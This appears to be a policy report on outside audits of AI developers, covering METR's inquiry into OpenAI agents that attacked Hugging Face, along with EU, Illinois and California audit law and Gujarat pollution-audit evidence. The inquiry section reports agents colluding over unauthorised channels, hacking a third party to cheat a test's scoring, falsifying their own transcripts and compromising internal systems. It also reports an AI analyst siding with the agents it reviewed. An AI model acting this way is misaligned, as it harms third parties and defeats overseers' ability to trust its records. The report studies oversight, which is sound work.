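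That may be a reasonable exchange if METR is willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, and it has done so. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR needed Anthropic's goodwill for access, but after seeing additional confidential material, it published a *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

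All of this work covered companies that had agreed to it, and a developer with more to hide could have refused. Relying on consent became a more serious problem two months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

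Other AI executives soon demanded details. OpenAI answered that it was conducting a review with external advisors and would publish what it learned (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for a separate analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

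On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions for the inquiry to cover, including which models took part, what instructions they had received, how they had worked together and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries in an earlier post. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

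The agreement left out other topics from METR's post, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were.

OpenAI set the period for investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and the records supported this. The team could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

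OpenAI planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 more, along with all 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, but much of this material arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions.

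During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they measured what they were missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 that were about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the author of only three. Fifteen is a small sample, but OpenAI repeated the test with a larger one and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

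The investigators ran their check again on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 new random messages to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They also learned on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 cases. They would not have known this if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned.

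The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but had no direct access to the company's systems. It relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident happened between 26 June and 6 July. It could not question the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

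**Redactions.** OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could remove any other non-public information. It allowed them at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest of the more than 100 in their private report. It also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

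OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen in advance.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth for six days' work. Brundage and colleagues had expected a whole AAL-1 audit to cost about that much.

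### An investigation that relied on the suspect

The team spent most of the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that read the transcripts and reported what seemed important. GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

The team used AI because there was so much material. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had each read a message every 20 seconds for 12 hours a day, together they would have read about 39,000 in six days, and none of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. Wijk and colleagues say that an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

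The investigators acknowledge that the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and that they could check only some of it. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records.

Bias was harder to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the plan. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but said they could not rule it out. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them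 Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation.

A model from another developer could have rechecked a sample of the conclusions. OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own premises. Such a model might share some of GPT-5.6 Sol's weaknesses but would have had no part in the attack.

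### Was the inquiry independent?

TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) criticised the work because one company made the tool, was the subject and provided the funding. It also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as saying the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

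This criticism is probably weakest on funding. METR did not profit from the credits spent on reading OpenAI's transcripts. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. But its other research uses significant amounts of free computing from these companies, so it would have something to lose if it fell out with one of them.

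Dependence on access is a more serious problem, which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They knew that embarrassing OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. Even if those claims are right, a team that didn't need another invitation might have written a harsher report.

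The investigators measured the gaps in the first sets of transcripts OpenAI gave them, told the company about them, and eventually got most of what was missing. OpenAI could have published and closed the matter after the first two days, but it brought the investigators back twice. The findings were unflattering to the company, and the investigators described the investigation's limitations at length. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for Redwood's readers, Greenblatt (2026) called OpenAI's sharing of staff time and transcripts "an excellent precedent".

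The inquiry was only partly independent by ISO/IEC's test of freedom from outside control. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, controlled entry to the building and could remove confidential facts from the report, but it did not write the conclusions. The inquiry provides fairly good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, mainly because the investigators tested how complete their records were.

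It provides much less evidence of whether OpenAI is competent and responsible. The agreement excluded the two questions that bear most directly on this, whether the safeguards were adequate and whether the repairs would work. The team also had no written criteria for judging the company, so its report was not an audit, and OpenAI could not have passed or failed. Letting outsiders in so early is some evidence of responsibility, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had let them examine its own conduct.

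Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that could work with groups such as METR. Such a body could have asked about the safeguards without OpenAI's consent.

Voluntary access lets outsiders investigate quickly. The METR team was at OpenAI 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face and published four weeks later, while a government inquiry might have spent that time in legal disputes with the company. But METR's speed depended on OpenAI wanting an inquiry. A company that expected worse findings would have more reason to refuse, so a voluntary system is least likely to produce an investigation when the public most needs one.

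### From visits to embedded assessors

OpenAI has since let METR examine one of its safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that a pilot stress test of the company's internal monitoring system had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). This was closer to an audit than anything in the August inquiry because it tested whether a control worked.

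Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, for its pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups and was glad that a company was doing this without being forced to. But he concluded that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI describes the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

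The August inquiry shows why employee-level access would matter. The investigators needed three visits and repeated requests to obtain records that an OpenAI researcher could help them find. An assessor with an employee's login could have searched for the missing transcripts on the first day and kept looking after 13 July.

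## What audits and certificates do laws and government agreements require?

The investigators who went to OpenAI in August 2026 could examine only what the company agreed to show them. A law can take that choice away from a developer, but few laws do so yet. The European Union lets many companies assess their own high-risk systems. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, and California has written rules for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. (New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring software.)

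### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems much as older EU laws treat lifts and medical devices. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so an American developer selling to a hospital in Lyon has the same duties as a French one.

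Buyers can easily mistake the CE mark for a certificate. It is the provider's own statement that the product complies with EU law, and the type of system determines whether anyone else has to check. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. (A notified body is an organisation that a national government has designated to carry out these assessments.)

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
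|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied the official technical standards, and otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers | The provider |
| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

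For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and verifies that it designed and monitors the software as documented. It can then apply the CE mark without outside approval. Regulators can ask for the documentation later, but until they do, an employer buying the software has only a first-party check to rely on.

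A notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation. It can examine the training and testing data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If it still can't reach a conclusion, it can ask for access to the trained model. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor certifies only the management system and would not normally ask for that access.

The 2024 text of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex, empowers the European Commission to move the other listed uses from self-assessment to outside assessment. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it was working badly.

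The triage tool in the earlier examples falls into two of these categories. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and if that were the only category that applied, the developer could assess itself. But software that guides treatment is usually also a medical device. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a provider whose system falls into both categories follows the procedure in the product law. For most medical software of this kind, that procedure requires assessment by a notified body, so the hospital would get an outside check that an employer buying hiring software would not.

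The preamble to the amendments also clarifies that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need an outside assessment, because some product laws let a manufacturer that has followed the official standards assess its own product. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and that system does need an outside assessment, the Commission will generally be responsible for assessing it before sale.

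The amendments postponed all this. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. A developer whose system falls into both categories would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

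The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. By late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management systems, and were still developing the rest, including those for measuring whether a system is accurate enough. Without a full set of standards to apply, a maker of face-recognition software would have to go to a notified body. A maker of hiring software could still assess itself, but it would have to interpret the law's general wording alone.

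Assessors could also be scarce. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies already approved under product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products take effect. Bodies can apply for designation under the AI Act at any time, but enough of them will need to do so by then.

### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

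A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers can use a voluntary code, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A company that signs this chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model for severe risks, alongside its own tests, and to give them adequate access and time. It does not need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the code, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early on and could not find any. In the second case, it is supposed to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

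These evaluators test what a model can do, and the code does not ask them to judge whether the company is well run. A company that does not sign the code may show compliance in another way. European Parliament Research points out that the Commission presents the code as comparable to official standards, but only the standards give a company a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

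### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required these companies to publish safety information and report serious incidents, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's briefing (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Neither state required anyone to audit what the companies published.

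The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue test exempts start-ups. The computing test is less reliable, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, and a very capable model could fall below the threshold.

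The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. The law would not cover a triage tool that missed emergencies one patient at a time, however many people it harmed.

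From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models it uses internally. The company must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

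Under the enacted text, the auditor examines compliance only with the section of the law that contains the framework and the related publication duties. Levi and colleagues describe a broader audit that covers the whole Act. The auditor does not have to check separately whether the company reported incidents to the state within 72 hours or followed the whistleblower protection rules, though the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

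Much of the audit therefore checks whether the company kept its own promises. Suppose a developer's framework states that staff will test every new model for attempts to evade monitoring before anyone uses it widely inside the company. The auditor looks at four models and finds that engineers had been using one for two weeks before the test. If that is a material deviation, the report has to describe and explain it and recommend any improvements. If the company had promised only to test models "at an appropriate time", the same two weeks might not have been a deviation at all. The law requires the company to have thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set them, so a vague or undemanding framework is easier to comply with than a strict one.

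Publication partly limits this problem. Competitors, journalists and researchers can compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who could only read files on a screen, without taking notes or making copies, would struggle to do the kind of check for missing records that the METR team did at OpenAI.

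The finished report must contain:

- whether the company has substantially complied, and any material deviations
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information examined
- the people who took part and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature.

The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify whether the auditor must provide limited or reasonable assurance. An auditor who wrote only that nothing suggesting noncompliance had come to their attention might not satisfy the requirement to describe whether the company complied. Even so, two auditors could do very different amounts of work before signing the same conclusion.

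### Who gets to read the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets, anything the law requires it to remove, and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, if it can do so safely.

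The law is less clear about how much the state can see. It gives officials access to the report on request "with redactions", which suggests that they may read no more than the public does. But another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some. If officials see only the redacted version, only the company and its auditor can tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

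The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the audit provisions don't require a company to reveal that it dismissed an auditor before the report was finished. A company could therefore hide a failed attempt, as sellers can in Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's model.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just large enough to need an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit of moderate depth would cost $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit. Skipping the audit every year would not save money, and the publicity might cost more than the fine.

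An unfavourable audit has no automatic consequence, but a company that breaks its own framework is liable to the same penalties, so the report could give the attorney general a reason to investigate. An Illinois auditor could also examine whether the company's safeguards against its own internal models worked as promised, which OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded.

### California's rules for auditors

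California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Together they aim to identify competent auditors, but they don't require companies to hire one. The Illinois law does require audits, but leaves companies to find a competent auditor themselves.

SB 813 creates a status for auditors called "independent verification organisation", or IVO. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and criteria. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. IVOs can charge those companies market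 rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

An earlier version of the bill had two kinds of standard for AI systems, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Audits would check whether a system complied with state law, and assessments would measure it against a separate "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard could have let a careful developer show that it did more than the law required. The enacted law has neither standard. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is good enough to become an IVO. Two IVOs could therefore assess the same developer in different ways, which would make their conclusions hard to compare.

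AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prints the enacted text alongside earlier versions, which show that legislators delayed the start date from January 2027. They also weakened a rule that would have barred auditors from going to work for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit.

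The state must publish a notice that being on the register is not an endorsement. Auditors must describe their procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. They may not audit systems they helped build. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's independence rules.

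Unlike the Illinois law, California's requires the audit report to describe the audit's limitations, including any significant gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Under such a rule, the report on METR's first two-day visit to OpenAI would have had to disclose the missing transcripts. But the auditor gives the California report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it, so Californians may never see it. Illinois residents will be able to read a redacted report, though it may not specify what the auditor couldn't see.

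Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Certificates as a legal defence

California's SB 813 lost its most disputed provision before it became law. The 2025 version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that this presumption was "rebuttable", so the injured person could still win by proving otherwise. The presumption would have protected developers less than immunity, though people often called it that.

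It could still have decided many cases. Suppose a certified triage tool ranks a stroke patient too low and the patient's family sues. Once the developer shows the court its certificate, the family has to produce evidence of carelessness, most of which is in the developer's test records and internal messages. A family with good lawyers might get that evidence, but others might settle or give up.

The proposal was attractive because it gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for an outside check. Developers would also have known in advance what counted as reasonable care, which is hard to judge when a technology is new and courts have decided few cases about it. If the certifier had been demanding, the public might have gained more from safer products than it lost from being less able to win lawsuits.

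Careless developers would have gained more from the presumption than careful ones. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $2 million a year in damages and a careless one expects to pay $10 million, and the presumption would defeat half of the claims against each. The certificate would save the careful developer $1 million a year and the careless one $5 million, so the careless one could afford to spend far more to find a certifier that would pass it. This would have reversed Spence's mechanism. Only a strict certifier could have kept the careless developer out, but the certifiers would have been private bodies competing for business.

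The tests behind a certificate could also be out of date. Someone injured by version 9 of a product might face a presumption based on tests of version 6. The bill provided for certifiers to withdraw certification from products that no longer met their requirements, but that would have helped only if the certifier noticed in time.

Under the enacted law, the fact that a developer had an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. A developer could use a thorough audit to show a court that it had been careful. An injured person might also be able to use the report, particularly if it listed the fault that caused the injury and the developer had not fixed it.

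### Federal promises and a secret test

The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. Its main alternative so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

The first firm dates came in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might examine, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The Accord does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs.

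Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. The president's involvement may still pressure companies that want government contracts or favourable treatment. But a promise to hire an auditor commits a company to much less than the Illinois law does. Someone reading about the appointment in January would still need to know what the auditor was allowed to see and whether anyone would publish the result.

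| Measure | Who needs an outside check | From | If they don't get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of some high-risk systems, including most medical AI that counts as high-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 | They may not lawfully sell the system |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2028 | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each time |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | January 2028 for IVO rules, January 2029 for the register | Not applicable |
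| White House Accord | The six companies that agreed | 31 December 2026 | No penalty |

The federal Great American AI Act is still a draft and California's ASSURE Act is still a bill, so neither requires anyone to have an audit. A federal law could, however, change what Illinois requires. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal law or official guidance that the state has recognised as equivalent, but the state can recognise only federal rules that include independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A federal law that overrode state laws could remove the Illinois audit without replacing it.

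The federal government also has an unpublished framework for testing AI models, dating from August 2026. There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Developers who knew the exact questions could train their models to pass, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one.

Those reasons apply more to the test questions than to other information about the tests. Schools keep exam papers secret until the day of the exam, but they publish the syllabus, the pass mark and usually the results. A government could similarly announce which dangers it tests for, what counts as a failure, which models it has tested and how many failed, without revealing the questions.

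If it publishes none of this, people outside government can't tell whether the test is strict or so lenient that a pass means almost nothing. They have to trust the government instead of the developer, and the government may have its own reasons to want the model released.

A secret check can still make people safer if officials find a dangerous fault and the developer repairs it. It could also support some public confidence if independent reviewers with security clearance examined the tests and reported publicly on whether they were demanding. METR's Frontier Risk Report worked a little like this. Without such a reviewer, the public has no evidence that it should trust a secret framework.

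### Who wants compulsory audits?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies. OpenAI's public position on audits is less definite. In September the company called for safety documentation, but a law requiring it could still leave any audit of that documentation to the developer.

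Large developers have an interest in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Illinois law partly addresses this concern by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Developers also have a more respectable reason to want compulsory audits, since a rule binding them all makes it harder for a careless rival to save money by skipping the work.

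Industry associations have mostly argued that it is too early for laws on AI audits. When California's Assembly considered AB 1405 in 2025, the Business Software Alliance sent a letter of concern saying that the audit industry was still developing and audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce went further and opposed the bill as it then stood. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and said that a register without such standards would "breed distrust".

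The objection to a register is reasonable, because people may well assume that a registered auditor is a good one, despite the notice on the state's website. The later start date gives the agency a year between publishing its criteria for IVOs and opening the register. But an auditor can register without becoming an IVO, so buyers may see registration, the less demanding status, most often.

Several civil society groups supported the California laws. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, wrote in June that the two bills, as they then stood, made up a "thoughtful and durable framework". The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the bills in Illinois and California, compares AI auditors to the accountants who check large companies' books. It also acknowledges that Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts, which suggests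 that the threat of ruin does not always keep auditors careful.

Other supporters of outside assessment are more cautious. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it warns that assessing AI well is an unsolved technical problem, because tests often fail to measure what assessors want to measure and nobody can easily predict how people will use a system.

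The business groups and the more cautious advocates therefore agree that audit methods are immature, and that compulsory audits using poor methods could produce false passes that appear to have the state's approval. They differ over what to do until methods improve. Waiting would avoid some bad audits, but assessors improve their methods partly by using them, as METR did at OpenAI. Illinois has given auditors and companies until 2028 to practise. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then, so that they can find and fix problems before they have to publish the results.

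## Who checks the auditors?

Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, and can replace them the next year. Suppose an audit firm charges the triage developer £60,000 a year. If the firm reports that the tool misses too many stroke patients, it could lose that fee for good, and other developers may hear that it is difficult to work with. The firm will probably keep the client if it passes the tool, and patients who come to harm may never learn that anyone audited the software.

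The arrangement can distort an honest auditor's judgement too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites researchers who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and her colleagues add that they know of no market in which the audited company doesn't hire the auditor directly.

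Under ISO/IEC's definition, an auditor paid by the developer can still be a third party. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve "third-party" for assessors who have no contract with the organization they assess. By their definition, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be second-party.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from industrial plants in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and send the readings to the state regulator.

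The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants were all telling the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

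Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
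- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might.

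Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but high enough not to look odd. They even seem to have reported readings just below the limit for some very clean plants, perhaps because making up a number was cheaper than measuring one.

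Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system were false passes. The new system reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. But some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

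A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the four economists belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

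The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time. When a plant was less than 50% over, the regulator did so less than 10% of the time, so the owner had little to fear from an honest report.

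The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped these, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the readings were genuine. They also estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures tentative.

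The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say what random assignment or pooled pay would have done alone. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period re-checkers might start colluding with auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives regulators and auditors no say in the match. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with earlier consultancy ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later guidelines.

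### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors had certificates, a limit on repeat work and the threat of being struck off, yet nearly a third of their readings were false passes. Governments now propose much the same safeguards for AI auditors. These safeguards may keep out incompetent auditors, but they do little to stop competent ones who have a reason not to measure accurately.

A regulator could apply the Gujarat system fairly directly to common AI products. There may be hundreds of triage tools, hiring tools and chatbots to audit, which is enough to assign them to auditors at random. A second team could check an audit by running the same triage tool on the same 2,000 patient records and comparing the results. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal for checking inspectors by secretly changing what they measure and seeing whether they report the change. This is easy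 to do with software, by planting faults, but awkward with a factory chimney.

Other parts of an AI audit are much harder to re-check. A pollution reading is a number that can be compared with a legal limit, but two careful auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety team has real authority. In such cases, an accuracy bonus would reward auditors for guessing what the re-checker will think.

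There are also few frontier developers and few people able to audit them. Suppose an oversight body re-checks one audit in five at random. An auditor who falsifies ten reports a year has an 11% chance of escaping notice, but the chance rises to 80% for one who falsifies a single report. The auditor of a frontier developer may sign one report a year, so a second team would have to re-check part of every audit. Randomly assigning a new auditor every year would also waste the months it takes to learn how such a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this. A regulator might assign an auditor for three years and not allow the developer to dismiss them.

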